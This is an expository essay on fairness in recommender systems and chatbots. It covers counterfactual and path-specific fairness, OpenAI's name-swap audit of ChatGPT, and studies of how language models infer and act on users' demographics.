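Even hiding the attribute perfectly would not make a system counterfactually fair. In the film example, suppose the site represents users with $A = 0$ by $U$ and users with $A = 1$ by $-U$, and $U$ is symmetric around zero. The representation then has the same distribution in both groups, so no classifier can use it to predict $A$ better than chance. Yet our user with $U = 0.5$ is represented by $-0.5$, and would have been represented by $0.5$ with the other attribute. Switching the attribute would change nearly every user's recommendations.

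This is again the gap between demographic parity and counterfactual fairness. Cui and colleagues' formal definition compares the recommendation lists of people who actually belong to different groups, without any intervention, so it is a form of demographic parity. Silva's objection also applies to the equation $T = 2A + U$, which simply assumes that a person would keep the same $U$ in the other group.

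Classifiers are still useful for finding failures. Under the conditions where Kusner and colleagues found that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, a system is not counterfactually fair if a classifier can predict $A$ from its final recommendations. If a classifier can predict $A$ only from the embeddings, the system may still be fair, because it may not use that part of the embedding.

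### Exempting some preferences

One response to the conflict is that counterfactual fairness forbids too much. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness for Recommender Systems*, give the example of a shop that recommends chopsticks to East Asian customers. Race affects the recommendation through culture, and few people would object. They use the term "over-fairness" for removing such influences along with stereotypes.

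They split a user's taste into $U_f$, which carries the acceptable influence of the attribute, and $U_b$, which carries the rest. Any influence counts as unfair unless there is a reason to accept it. With the user's other features held fixed, the bias is the change in the predicted rating $R$ when the attribute changes along the unfair path only:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(U_f(a), U_b(a')) \mid A = a\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[R(U_f(a), U_b(a)) \mid A = a\big]$$

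A recommender that uses only $U_f$ has no such bias. Suppose that of the 2 points that $A$ adds to our user's taste for romances, 1.5 come from culture and 0.5 from stereotypes. Removing only the stereotypes leaves a taste of 2.0, which is much closer to the real 2.5 than the 0.5 left after removing all of $A$'s effect.

Viewing data don't show that split, only the total of 2. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use items that some users have reported as unfair, and train a network to infer $U_b$ for everyone else. They tested this method on data modeled on LinkedIn job recommendations, with age, gender and education as the protected attributes. Recall is the share of a user's held-out choices that appear in the top 20 recommendations, and the last column gives the rate at which unfair items appeared in the top 10.

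| Recommender | Recall | Unfair items |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the protected attributes | 0.206 | 0.072 |
| Does not see them | 0.167 | 0.070 |
| Filters out all their influence | 0.157 | 0.059 |
| Filters out only the unfair part | 0.202 | 0.065 |

The selective method avoided 93% of the accuracy loss from full filtering and achieved 56% of full filtering's reduction in unfair items. That is a good tradeoff if the labels are right. But LinkedIn had no reports of unfairness, so the researchers counted job ads that users had dismissed as unfair. People dismiss ads for many reasons, such as a long commute, and these labels miss cases where a user was never shown a suitable job.

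*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) calculates how much accuracy each causal path contributes and how much removing it would improve fairness. It finds that accuracy and fairness are almost always in tension on real data. A designer could use the calculation to remove paths that contribute little accuracy, but it cannot show which paths are unfair.

An auditor without a causal model can at least check whether using the attribute brings the recommendations closer to what a user likes. *CFaiRLLM* (2024) compares a language model's recommendations with and without the attribute in the prompt, then compares both lists with the user's known preferences. If naming a user's gender makes the list less accurate, the model is stereotyping, and the user's preferences do not justify the change.

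### Letting users choose

Li et al. and Hua et al. avoid deciding which influences are fair by letting users choose which attributes can affect their recommendations. Users can turn off gendered film recommendations or keep them, as they prefer. This seems right for films, as long as people can find the setting.

Users often can't opt out of recommendations learned from their history. In October 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam ruled on a similar choice, the option under the EU's Digital Services Act to have a feed that doesn't use profiling. The court found that Meta had broken the law by failing to preserve users' choice of a chronological feed, and ordered it to keep the setting when people reopened the app (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). The case also concerned how hard the option was to find on Facebook and Instagram (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective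 by design*).

Users may also decline protection that others think they need. *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations* (2021) describes a study in which more than 200 college students generally preferred a career recommender that used gender to one with the bias removed. Their preference may itself come from the stereotypes that the debiased system was meant to correct, which makes it a weaker argument for giving them what they want than a preference about films would be.

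In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook had reinforced gender stereotypes by mainly showing women ads for "typically female professions" (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). Ads for mechanics went mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women, according to the broadcaster KVIA. A woman who never saw the mechanic's job would have had no reason to change her settings. The complaints came from campaign groups, and the Institute had to decide whether the delivery of the ads amounted to indirect discrimination, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

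A dating app recommends people, so one user's preference can harm someone else. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) discusses a 2023 decision in which the same Institute told the app Breeze to prevent its algorithm from discriminating against dark-skinned users. A setting that protects only the person who receives recommendations would not help those users.

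### Where the tastes came from

Both replies assume that people's choices are a reasonable guide to what they want. Zhu and colleagues point out that an earlier recommender may have shown certain items mostly to one group, making that group's clicks look like a preference. Chien and Danks (2023), in *Fairness Vs. Personalization*, add that even without such bias, a search history is weak evidence of a person's values. People search for help with homework, on behalf of a friend, or to see what the other side thinks, and two people with the same history can want different things.

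Every experiment above measures accuracy by whether the system predicts a choice the user made in the past. If unequal treatment shaped those choices, a system that corrects for it will score lower. The reported losses may therefore overstate what users would lose, though these tests cannot measure by how much. This objection has limits, because all tastes have causes, and a site that discounted every taste with a social origin would have little left to base its recommendations on.

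Chien and Danks propose a different standard, which limits how many further searches anyone should need before a given piece of content becomes reachable, without comparing users. In their example, someone who has only ever searched for cats types "bengal toys" and gets toys for Bengal cats. This meets the standard if a few searches about dogs would bring up dog toys. The film site could likewise keep serving our user's taste of 2.5, as long as a little interest in thrillers would change the list. The standard works less well for the job ads, because a woman has to know that the mechanic's job exists before she can search for it.

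## ChatGPT's answers to the same question under different names

A first name reveals much less about a user than a viewing history does, and hardly any request to a chatbot depends on it. If ChatGPT gives Ashley and Andrew different advice about the same broken spreadsheet, their needs probably don't justify the difference. Economists have long tested for discrimination by changing only the name. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out thousands of fictitious job applications. Those with White-sounding names such as Emily or Greg got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha or Jamal.

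Eloundou and colleagues applied the method to ChatGPT in October 2024 to measure first-person fairness, or fairness toward the user. They replayed real users' requests, whereas earlier audits of generated text had mostly relied on templates written by researchers.

### Replaying real requests

The main dataset holds 1.1 million English prompts, with personal details removed, that ChatGPT Plus subscribers wrote between late 2023 and January 9, 2024. The researchers kept only the first message of each chat. They could not replay a whole conversation under a new name, because a different first answer might have led the user to write a different second message.

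To see where bias occurs, the researchers sorted the prompts by task. GPT-4o labeled a sample of 10,000 prompts and proposed categories, so nobody had to read private chats. This produced 66 tasks in nine domains, from debugging code to writing a birthday message. Only 30% of a further 11.4 million prompts fitted any of these tasks, so the task-level results leave out most of what people ask, although a separate random sample of 100,000 prompts includes requests of every kind.

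The researchers then generated new answers to each prompt under different names. They put the name either in the user's Custom Instructions, in a sentence such as "My name is Ashley", or in ChatGPT's Memory feature. Real memories can contain far more than a name, but this experiment varied only the name. For gender, they used the 15 female and 15 male names with the most recorded births in the United States since 1960. For race, they used 320 names, 40 for each gender in each of four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White). Racial comparisons kept gender the same, so an Asian woman's name was compared with a White woman's. For each prompt, they generated answers for two random names per group, which gave four pairs for each comparison between two groups.

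### Subtracting the reverse stereotypes

GPT-4o also rated the pairs. For gender, it received the request and the two answers and had to choose which of three statements was most true: that giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, that the reverse would be, or that neither would be.

The researchers didn't tell GPT-4o which group had received each answer in a pair. In an earlier version they did, and it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the group labels on a pair, it often rated the swapped pair harmful too, which contradicted its first rating. Without the labels, GPT-4o had to identify which answer was the stereotypically female one, and this reduced the false positives. It also rated every pair twice, once in each order, in case the order affected its choice.

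Even with a perfect rater, some pairs will look like stereotypes by chance. One prompt in the study asks for five simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose that ChatGPT picks either meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In 25% of pairs the woman will then get education projects and the man engineering projects, which looks like a harmful stereotype. But in another 25% they will get the opposite. The score for a prompt $x$ therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

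$$h(x) = h_F(x) - h_R(x)$$

The forward rate, $h_F(x)$, is the probability that the rater finds a harmful stereotype in the direction the answers actually went. The reverse rate, $h_R(x)$, is the probability that it finds one in the opposite direction. With an even split for both groups, the score is $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$.

Suppose women get the education projects 60% of the time and men 40% of the time. The forward rate is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, the reverse rate is $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, and the score is 0.20, the same as the difference between 60% and 40%. When answers fall into two types like this, the score for one prompt equals the demographic parity gap.

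The subtraction also addresses much of the problem Yang and colleagues raised, which is that harmless paraphrases change models' answers too. There is no reason to expect a paraphrase to shift answers toward stereotypes for one group in particular, so its effects should cancel over many prompts. A result from a single prompt can be fragile. In the ECE request, the difference between the two names disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

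The final figure for a task is the average of $h(x)$ over its prompts, so real bias can cancel here as well. A model that pushed women toward nursing on one prompt and men toward nursing on another would average zero. Eloundou and colleagues report rarely seeing prompts with a negative score, so cancellation probably didn't matter much in practice. Across the 66 tasks, the reverse rate was about a tenth of the forward rate, so chance explains little of what the rater flagged.

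### Results by task, by channel and by training stage

The quality of the answers did not depend on the name. GPT-4o scored GPT-4o mini's answers to the 100,000 random prompts on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and tone. The differences between women's and men's names were all under 0.1%, the largest difference between racial groups was 0.15%, and none were statistically significant.

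Harmful gender stereotypes were rare but measurable. On random prompts, the net rate was below 0.1% for all six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to the early reasoning model o1-preview. The rates were highest for open-ended tasks, especially writing a story. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% on stories, while every other model stayed below 1% on every task. Racial stereotypes generally scored lower than gender stereotypes. Among the racial groups, gender stereotypes were strongest for White-sounding names and weakest for Asian-sounding ones.

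With GPT-4o mini, a name in Memory produced about twice the rate of harmful stereotypes that the same kind of name produced in Custom Instructions, although the worst tasks were much the same in both channels. One likely reason is that ChatGPT surrounds Custom Instructions with text stating that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests. The text also instructs the model to consider silently how closely the profile relates to the request, and to acknowledge the profile only when the connection is direct. If that text is the cause, a few sentences of instructions can cut the rate of harmful stereotypes roughly in half.

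Eloundou and colleagues also tested four models after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, using 19 tasks, most of which had shown bias. The finished models had rates of bias 3 to 12 times lower. One user's prompt was "44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini's answer under the name Melissa was about a ratio of adults to infants, and its answer under the name Anthony was about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model's answer under both names was that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

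The improvement appeared in all 19 tasks, but the comparison can't isolate its cause, since OpenAI may have applied other corrections in the same period. It also doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally reduces bias, because training with other reward signals can increase it. In the "44:4" example, the earlier model failed to identify what the user wanted and relied on associations with the name. The finished model interpreted the question correctly, so the name had less influence on its answer, and some of the improvement in fairness may therefore just reflect greater competence.

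### Whether people see the same stereotypes

These rates all depend on GPT-4o's judgment. To check that judgment, the researchers showed crowd workers pairs of answers to prompts from public datasets. For gender, they chose 50 pairs that covered the whole range of GPT-4o's scores, and neither the workers nor the model knew which answer belonged to which group. They did the same for the racial comparisons, with workers drawn evenly from the two groups being compared. They also tried other language models as raters. The table gives the correlation between each model's scores and the average human score, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

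| Comparison | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's and men's names | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Asian and White names | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Black and White names | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Hispanic and White names | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

Agreement was strong for gender, where GPT-4o and the workers agreed on the direction of the stereotype in 90% of pairs. For the Hispanic comparison, they agreed in only 42%. Direction means little when both scores are close to zero, as many were, but the correlation was also weak, at 0.34.

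This makes the racial results hard to interpret. A low rate of racial stereotypes could mean that ChatGPT produced few of them, or that GPT-4o failed to recognize them. Eloundou and colleagues say that models from other companies did not agree with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. That is true for three of the four comparisons, but on the Hispanic one Llama's correlation was twice GPT-4o's. The samples are small enough that the gap could be partly due to chance. Still, rerunning the Hispanic comparison with Llama would have been worthwhile before concluding much about it.

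Crowd workers can only flag stereotypes they notice in a single pair of answers, so GPT-4o's high agreement with them is also limited as evidence. If a stereotype is so familiar that most people overlook it, GPT-4o could agree with them perfectly and miss it too.

### A search for differences that nobody specified

Some differences are invisible in any one pair and show up only across thousands. To find them, the researchers used a search in four steps:

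1. Brainstorming: GPT-4o reads seven prompts at a time, each with an answer for either group, and lists differences that occur more than once, in at most six words each. It does this for many batches.
2. Consolidation: GPT-4o turns each difference into a question, such as "Which response uses simpler language?", and removes duplicates.
3. Labeling: GPT-4o answers every question for every pair of answers.
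4. Selection: the researchers keep the differences that are statistically significant. Since testing many questions is bound to produce some false alarms, they raise the bar in proportion to the number of questions.

The result for each question is the share of pairs in which GPT-4o picked the answer given to the woman, with ties split evenly. A share of 50% means no overall difference. If GPT-4o rates 80 of 100 pairs as ties and picks the woman's answer in 12 of the other 20, the share is $40 + 12 = 52\%$.

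On random prompts, GPT-4o mini's answers to women used simpler language in 52.1% of pairs and were more concise in 51.3%. The answers to men more often added context and specific examples. The pattern was similar for career advice, where women got slightly more personable answers and men slightly more detailed ones. Users with Asian and Hispanic names got slightly longer and more formal answers than users with White names, but this search found no significant differences between the answers to users with Black names and users with White names.

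These gaps are tiny, and the labels used to measure them are not very reliable. GPT-4o's judgments about simple language correlated at only 0.48 with those of human raters. In one pair, both answers corrected the sentence "I are to finish this". GPT-4o labeled the first as simpler with complete certainty, while human raters leaned slightly toward the second. Eloundou and colleagues accordingly present these results more as a proof of concept than as firm conclusions.

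The search can still find patterns that the stereotype score misses. A rater who sees one pair of answers at a time won't flag a plain-language explanation of a bug as a harmful stereotype. But if a chatbot gave women such explanations slightly more often over millions of requests, the pattern would be familiar and unwelcome. The quality scores might not reveal it either, because a simple explanation can be as accurate and clear as a technical one.

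### Differences that OpenAI is willing to keep

CAFFE, the testing framework from Parziale and colleagues, fails a model whenever two answers differ too much. The stereotype score penalizes a difference only if the rater finds it harmful. This is because OpenAI wants ChatGPT to adapt to its users' preferences without harmful bias, according to *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), the company's summary of the study. The summary reports that less than 1% of the differences that names caused reflected a harmful stereotype. A rule against all differences would have counted the rest as failures too, including ones as trivial as greeting Jack with "Hey" and Jill with "Hi".

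Some of the permitted differences are plainly correct. GPT-4o mini's recommendation letters more often contained female pronouns when the user had a woman's name. People often ask for a draft letter about themselves to give to a referee, and in that case "she" is probably the right pronoun for a user named Jennifer. Under strict counterfactual fairness, the chatbot couldn't use the name even to choose a pronoun. Eloundou and colleagues also consider it reasonable for a chatbot to address users by name or fill in their forms. They add that a chatbot that never responded would have no name bias, and that ignoring stored information altogether isn't the goal.

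Stories are less clear-cut. Users with women's names more often got a story with a female main character, in 52.7% of pairs. OpenAI lists this among the differences that some users might welcome and others might not. A girl who asks for an adventure story may be delighted to get a heroine, but a writer named Emily who is drafting a novel about a sea captain did not ask for her own gender to influence the story.

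Racial stereotypes scored low on most tasks, but restaurant recommendations were an exception, because the model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. This looks much like the story case, since the model guesses a taste from a name in both. It also resembles Zhu and colleagues' harmless example of the shop that recommends chopsticks. But GPT-4o tended to rate the restaurant suggestion as harmful, unlike the story.

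Reasonable people could defend either verdict, and the instructions to GPT-4o don't settle the matter because they don't define a harmful stereotype. OpenAI concedes that the definition needs more work. Scoring only harmful differences is a sensible way to allow personalization, but it relies on a language model to decide which differences are acceptable, which is the hard question. A user's own words would often be a better guide than their name or the model's judgment. For example, if a user has told ChatGPT that they love Vietnamese food, it has a reason to suggest a Vietnamese restaurant, whatever their name is.

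### The test in later system cards

All six models in the study are obsolete, but OpenAI made the method part of its standard evaluations and publishes scores for newer models in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a changed version of the test, in which the user opens the chat by giving a name, the model greets the user by that name, and the user then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." The test uses more than 600 requests on which GPT-4o mini had shown a lot of bias. GPT-4o is still the rater, and the comparison covers only gender.

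OpenAI considers these requests about ten times harder than ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by 10 to estimate the difference in everyday use (lower is better).

| Model | Published score | Score before dividing by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0128 | 0.128 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.00997 | 0.0997 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0088 | 0.088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 | 0.112 |

The scores fell over three releases and then rose again, but GPT-5.5's score is within the margin of error of the previous two models' scores, so there is no clear trend.

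The level of the scores is harder to explain than the trend. A published score of 0.0112 implies a difference of about 1% in everyday use, roughly ten times the ceiling of 0.1% that the 2024 study found on random prompts. The newer models may be more biased, but nothing else in the card suggests it, and it's more likely that the two figures aren't comparable. A name that the user has just typed and the model has just repeated is likely to affect the answer more than one in a stored profile, and dividing by 10 corrects for this only crudely. Either way, the published score shouldn't be read as the share of ordinary chats that contain a stereotype.

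Choosing the requests by GPT-4o mini's failures also becomes a bigger problem over time. A newer model could avoid all of those failures but have different ones, and it would still score well on these requests. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes a framework that instead keeps rewriting its questions to focus on subjects where the model being tested shows more bias, such as parental care when the attribute is sex. The framework can state the attribute outright or suggest it through a first name.

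OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) repeats the test under bias evaluations and charts the scores without saying whether the new models did better or worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) follows its alignment section with one on monitorability, meaning how easily monitors can detect misbehavior, where the two earlier cards had their bias section. The new order doesn't prove that OpenAI has dropped the test, but a buyer or regulator would have trouble following the score from one model to the next.

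Outsiders can repeat only part of the 2024 study. Its prompts are private, but Eloundou and colleagues published the system messages that ChatGPT uses for Custom Instructions, so anyone with access to the models can insert a name or any other profile and compare the answers. They could not publish the equivalent for Memory, where the study found more bias. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that companies deploying these systems should go further by responsibly disclosing information about their users and about personalization, and by evaluating fairness at several levels.

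### A name is not a race or a gender

Some philosophers and social scientists have a more basic objection to experiments of this kind, which are supposed to show what happens when race or gender changes and everything else stays the same. They argue that such a change is incoherent.

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that audit studies treat race as a surface trait that can be switched while the person underneath stays the same. The title refers to a comedy sketch based on the same idea, in which Murphy puts on makeup, passes for a White man and discovers that White people secretly give each other things for free. In her view, race is a social position made up of the meanings, expectations and disadvantages that a society attaches to certain people,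 so removing all of these to isolate the effect of "race itself" would leave nothing that deserves to be called race.

Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann direct the argument at causal models in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). Intervening on $A$ in such a model assumes that $A$ is separate from its effects, so that an effect could change while $A$ still represented the same attribute. They reply that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. For example, being expected to care for children is arguably part of what it means to be a woman in a given society, rather than an effect of being one. The arrow from $A$ to $X$ would then be a mistake, because a thing can't cause a part of itself.

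Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart reach a similar conclusion from the theory of counterfactuals in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021). To judge whether "she would have got the loan if she had been White" is true, we have to know what else would have been different, and that depends on what race is. They argue that social categories often can't be manipulated in the way such counterfactuals require, and they urge caution in using counterfactuals to assess fairness.

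These arguments seriously weaken the idea of a single correct counterfactual person, but they weaken the ChatGPT experiment much less because it doesn't need one. Researchers can replace "Emily" with "Lakisha" in a stored profile and run ChatGPT to see what it would have answered under the other name, without changing anyone's race or gender. The experiment measures the effect of a signal, which is also how Kusner and colleagues understood randomized names.

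However, if the experiment measures the effect of a signal, its results are about names, and applying them to the people who have those names requires a further argument. A name can also suggest age, social class, religion or country of birth. The Asian names in the study include Vietnamese, Korean, Chinese, Indian and Japanese ones, and a few, such as "An", "In" and "My", are also common English words. A model may interpret "My name is In" as a typing error. Asian-sounding names produced the smallest gender stereotypes, possibly because the models couldn't identify which of those names belonged to women.

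In another experiment, Eloundou and colleagues replaced the name with a direct statement, "I'm a woman. I live in Canada.", and compared the answers with those for a profile that only mentioned Canada. The tasks with the most harmful stereotypes were almost exactly the same as with names, but the rates were lower. This may be partly because the experiment compared a woman with a user of unstated gender rather than with a man. A model trained to be careful about gender may also recognize an explicit statement more readily than a hint.

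Kohler-Hausmann also argues that no measured difference amounts to discrimination on its own. One first needs an account of what the category means in a society and which ways of acting on that meaning are wrong. The stereotype score is partly consistent with this view, because it is meant to count only differences that reflect a harmful stereotype. Whether a difference does so is the kind of moral question that she says nobody can avoid, though Eloundou and colleagues leave the answer to GPT-4o.

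The study varies only the user's name, which limits its results more than the philosophical objection does. According to its limitations section, swapping names can't show how ChatGPT reacts to a user's writing style or choice of subject.

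## Chatbots that guess who the user is from the conversation

The best answer to "What color is a football?" is "brown" for an American and "black and white" for a Briton, and the spelling of "color" hints at which of them is asking. Jin and colleagues use the term "implicit personalization" for a model's use of such hints to choose its answer.

In terms of their causal graph, a model does this if changing the background $B$ that it infers, while the meaning of the question stays the same, changes the distribution of answers $Y$:

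$$P(Y \mid \text{do}(B = b_0)) \neq P(Y \mid \text{do}(B = b_1))$$

The "do" marks an intervention. Since nobody can set $B$ directly, Jin and colleagues compare the answers to pairs of questions that differ only in style. If the answers are numbers, they take the difference within each pair, flip the signs at random thousands of times, and count how often the resulting average is as large as the real one. For free text, they score the similarity of the two answers in each pair and test whether the median score falls below a threshold chosen in advance.

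They applied this to 1,650 questions that Americans and Britons would answer differently, half about facts and half about opinions. They used GPT-4 to add words such as "metro" to the questions, then swapped these words for British equivalents such as "tube". All seven models, from 2023, counted as personalizing, with average similarities between 0.83 and 0.85. That result depends on the threshold and on how similar two answers would be after a harmless paraphrase.

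The graph also assumes that style affects the answer only through a guess about the user. But the spelling "colour" may occur near mentions of soccer more often in the training text, so a model could answer "black and white" without representing anyone's nationality. In that case, a method that removes guesses about the user would not stop the behavior.

### When guessing is acceptable

Jin and colleagues propose judging each use of implicit personalization with questions from three schools of moral philosophy, rather than treating the practice as good or bad in itself. A consequentialist asks whether the tailored answer does more good than the untailored one, for whom, and over what period. A deontologist asks whether using the user's inferred background for the purpose at hand breaks a rule, such as a privacy or anti-discrimination law. A contractualist asks whether people would accept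 the practice after discussing it openly, and whether users know about it and have consented.

Adapting the football answer does well on the first two questions. Writing worse essays for people who use African American English does badly on all of them. The case is mixed when a user says that the earth is flat and then asks whether vaccines cause autism. An answer that fits the user's outlook may please them but spreads a falsehood. When the user stated a false belief rather than a true one before an unrelated question, GPT-4's accuracy fell 7 points from 89%, and Llama-2-70B's fell 9 points from 71%.

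GPT-4 rewrote 518 essay prompts in African American English and in the style of a second-language speaker, the seven models wrote the essays, and an automatic scorer graded them. Six of the seven models have a p-value below 0.005 for at least one pair of styles, well under the paper's threshold of 0.017, although Jin and colleagues report a disparity only for Alpaca, an early open model. These results don't support a finding of no disparity, but they don't show a general bias against either group, because the differences run in both directions.

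Current chatbots do worst on the contractualist questions, since few users know that their spelling can affect the answer. In the football example, a chatbot can easily avoid guessing by mentioning both balls. This adds only one sentence, and the answer is also right for a British user who lives in Chicago. Guessing is easier to defend when covering every possibility would make the answer long or useless.

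### What stereotyped topics do to a model's picture of the user

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tests directly whether chatbots guess who the user is. It uses 14,000 conversations built from templates and three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The simulated user says hello and then asks for advice in six rounds about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. In one version the user likes things that people stereotypically associate with a group, such as miso soup or beer. In another the user likes neutral things, such as bread and water. Most of the 404 stereotyped items come from social science articles.

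At the end of each conversation, the researchers added the words "I think the race of this user is" and read the model's internal activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained on introductions in which the user either named a group or gave no information. They also prompted the model as the user, both directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", and indirectly, with requests such as one for a story about a festival from the user's own culture.

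When users had not stated their identity, asking the chatbots directly what they had inferred missed most of what the probes detected. The models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers. But after conversations about stereotypically Asian interests, the probe classified Gemma's user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Llama's festival story for one such user featured Korean street food and K-pop.

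However, a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Probes can also be wrong. After neutral conversations, the probes for Llama and Gemma tended to classify the user as a child. A model could also write about Korean food because the user had just been discussing Asian food, without inferring the user's race.

Other simulated users stated their identity at the start and then discussed interests associated with a different group. For example, a man asked about clothing design. Stating an identity helped, but the models still sometimes inferred the wrong one. In the probe results, Llama assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points. These errors are hard to defend on any moral theory, since the user has already stated their identity.

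Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to correct these errors by adding the probe's weights for a chosen group to the model's internal numbers while it answered. Steering toward the user's stated identity worked well, making that group the most probable ending of the test sentence in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. When the steering was too strong, the answer was reduced to the group's name. For users who had stated no identity, the researchers steered toward "no information". This mostly failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before.

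Counterfactual fairness would require the intervention that failed. Steering a model toward a user's stated gender makes its output depend more on gender, although it then depends on the gender the user stated rather than one the model guessed.

### Suppressing the signal inside the model

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, August 2026) had more success at removing the influence of such hints. The researchers had GPT-4o write pairs of dialogues on the same subjects. One dialogue in each pair contained hints about the user, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games, and the other had neutral details in their place. Both ended with a request for five films. The researchers ran 50 pairs for each of nine groups on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how far the films' plot summaries differed in meaning,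 and what share of the films GPT-4o associated with the group.

Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, but hints that the user was White did not change any model's recommendations. This may be because the models already treat a user who gives no hints as White.

To find where this happens, the researchers used activation patching. They copied the internal numbers from the hinted dialogue into the neutral one, a layer at a time, and checked how far the probabilities for the next token moved toward those of the hinted dialogue. In the layers that mattered most, they then measured the size of the difference:

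$$s = \frac{\lVert A_{\text{hinted}} - A_{\text{neutral}} \rVert}{\lVert A_{\text{request}} \rVert}$$

Each $A$ is the list of numbers at the last token of the prompt, and $A_{\text{request}}$ comes from the film request with no dialogue before it. Recommendations tended to change more for pairs with a larger $s$. The correlation reached 0.87 for Llama-3-8B when the hints suggested the user was Asian, and was weak where the recommendations hardly changed.

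Averaging the differences over many pairs gives a direction $v$ for each attribute, which the researchers scaled to length 1 and subtracted from the model's internal numbers $h$ while it answered:

$$h' = h - \alpha \, (v \cdot h) \, v$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is the projection that Cui and colleagues applied to recommenders, and it deletes the signal. But most of the strongest results come from $\alpha = 5$, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as large. For example, if $v = (1, 0)$ and $h = (3, 1)$, the result is $(-12, 1)$.

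In dialogues that hinted at both race and age, removing the race direction from Qwen3-8B lowered the share of race-associated films by 0.059 at $\alpha = 1$ and by 0.128 at $\alpha = 5$. In a list of five films, that is about 0.3 fewer such films at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.6 fewer at $\alpha = 5$. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by at most 2.8 points.

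Neither the internal method nor an instruction to ignore demographics is dependable yet. Yan and colleagues report that the internal method changed Qwen3-8B's recommendations by up to 9.2 times as much as the instruction did. The ratio is that high mainly because the instruction had almost no effect in that case (0.006, compared with 0.055 for the internal method). On Llama-3-8B, the instruction sometimes did better, cutting the share of gender- and age-associated films by 0.054 to 0.076 while the internal method didn't reduce it at all.

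The paper's ethics section warns that children benefit from getting children's films, and that suppressing the age signal could remove this protection along with the stereotypes. The warning matters because hints of childhood were one of only two kinds of hint that affected every model. A developer might reasonably want to keep the adaptation to age and drop the adaptation to race, but the method rarely allows this. It significantly reduced the targeted kind of film in seven of 18 tests, and the other attribute's share stayed unchanged in only three of those seven. In the Qwen3-8B example, the share of age-associated films fell by 0.104 when the researchers removed the race direction. They describe their method as a diagnostic tool that is not ready for deployment.

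### What happens with real conversations

Few people mention one stereotypical interest after another. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) instead took its hints about identity from PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people who reported their gender, ethnicity, age and other traits. The researchers placed each conversation before a question whose answer should not depend on the user's identity. The questions covered legal rights, politically charged facts, whether a symptom called for a doctor, whether the user qualified for a government benefit, and what salary to request for a given job.

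Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B both answered differently for different groups of users. In some subject areas, responses to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users or between women and men. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits. Older users were less likely to be advised to see a doctor for the same symptoms, and more likely to get a conservative answer to a factual question about politics.

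These differences were often small, and the largest salary gap was just over $400. For yes-or-no questions, Kearney and colleagues compared the model's probability of saying "yes", so a question could count as sensitive even if the more likely answer was the same for everyone. For medicine and law, they also chose the questions on which each model was least certain, where a slight influence has the most effect.

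*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, a follow-up by Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), recorded the actual answers of three models, including the recent Qwen3.6 27B. Even between the groups furthest apart, the models answered at most two questions in 50 differently, and the significant gaps in recommended salary averaged $342. Individual conversations changed the recommended salary far more, by up to $20,000.

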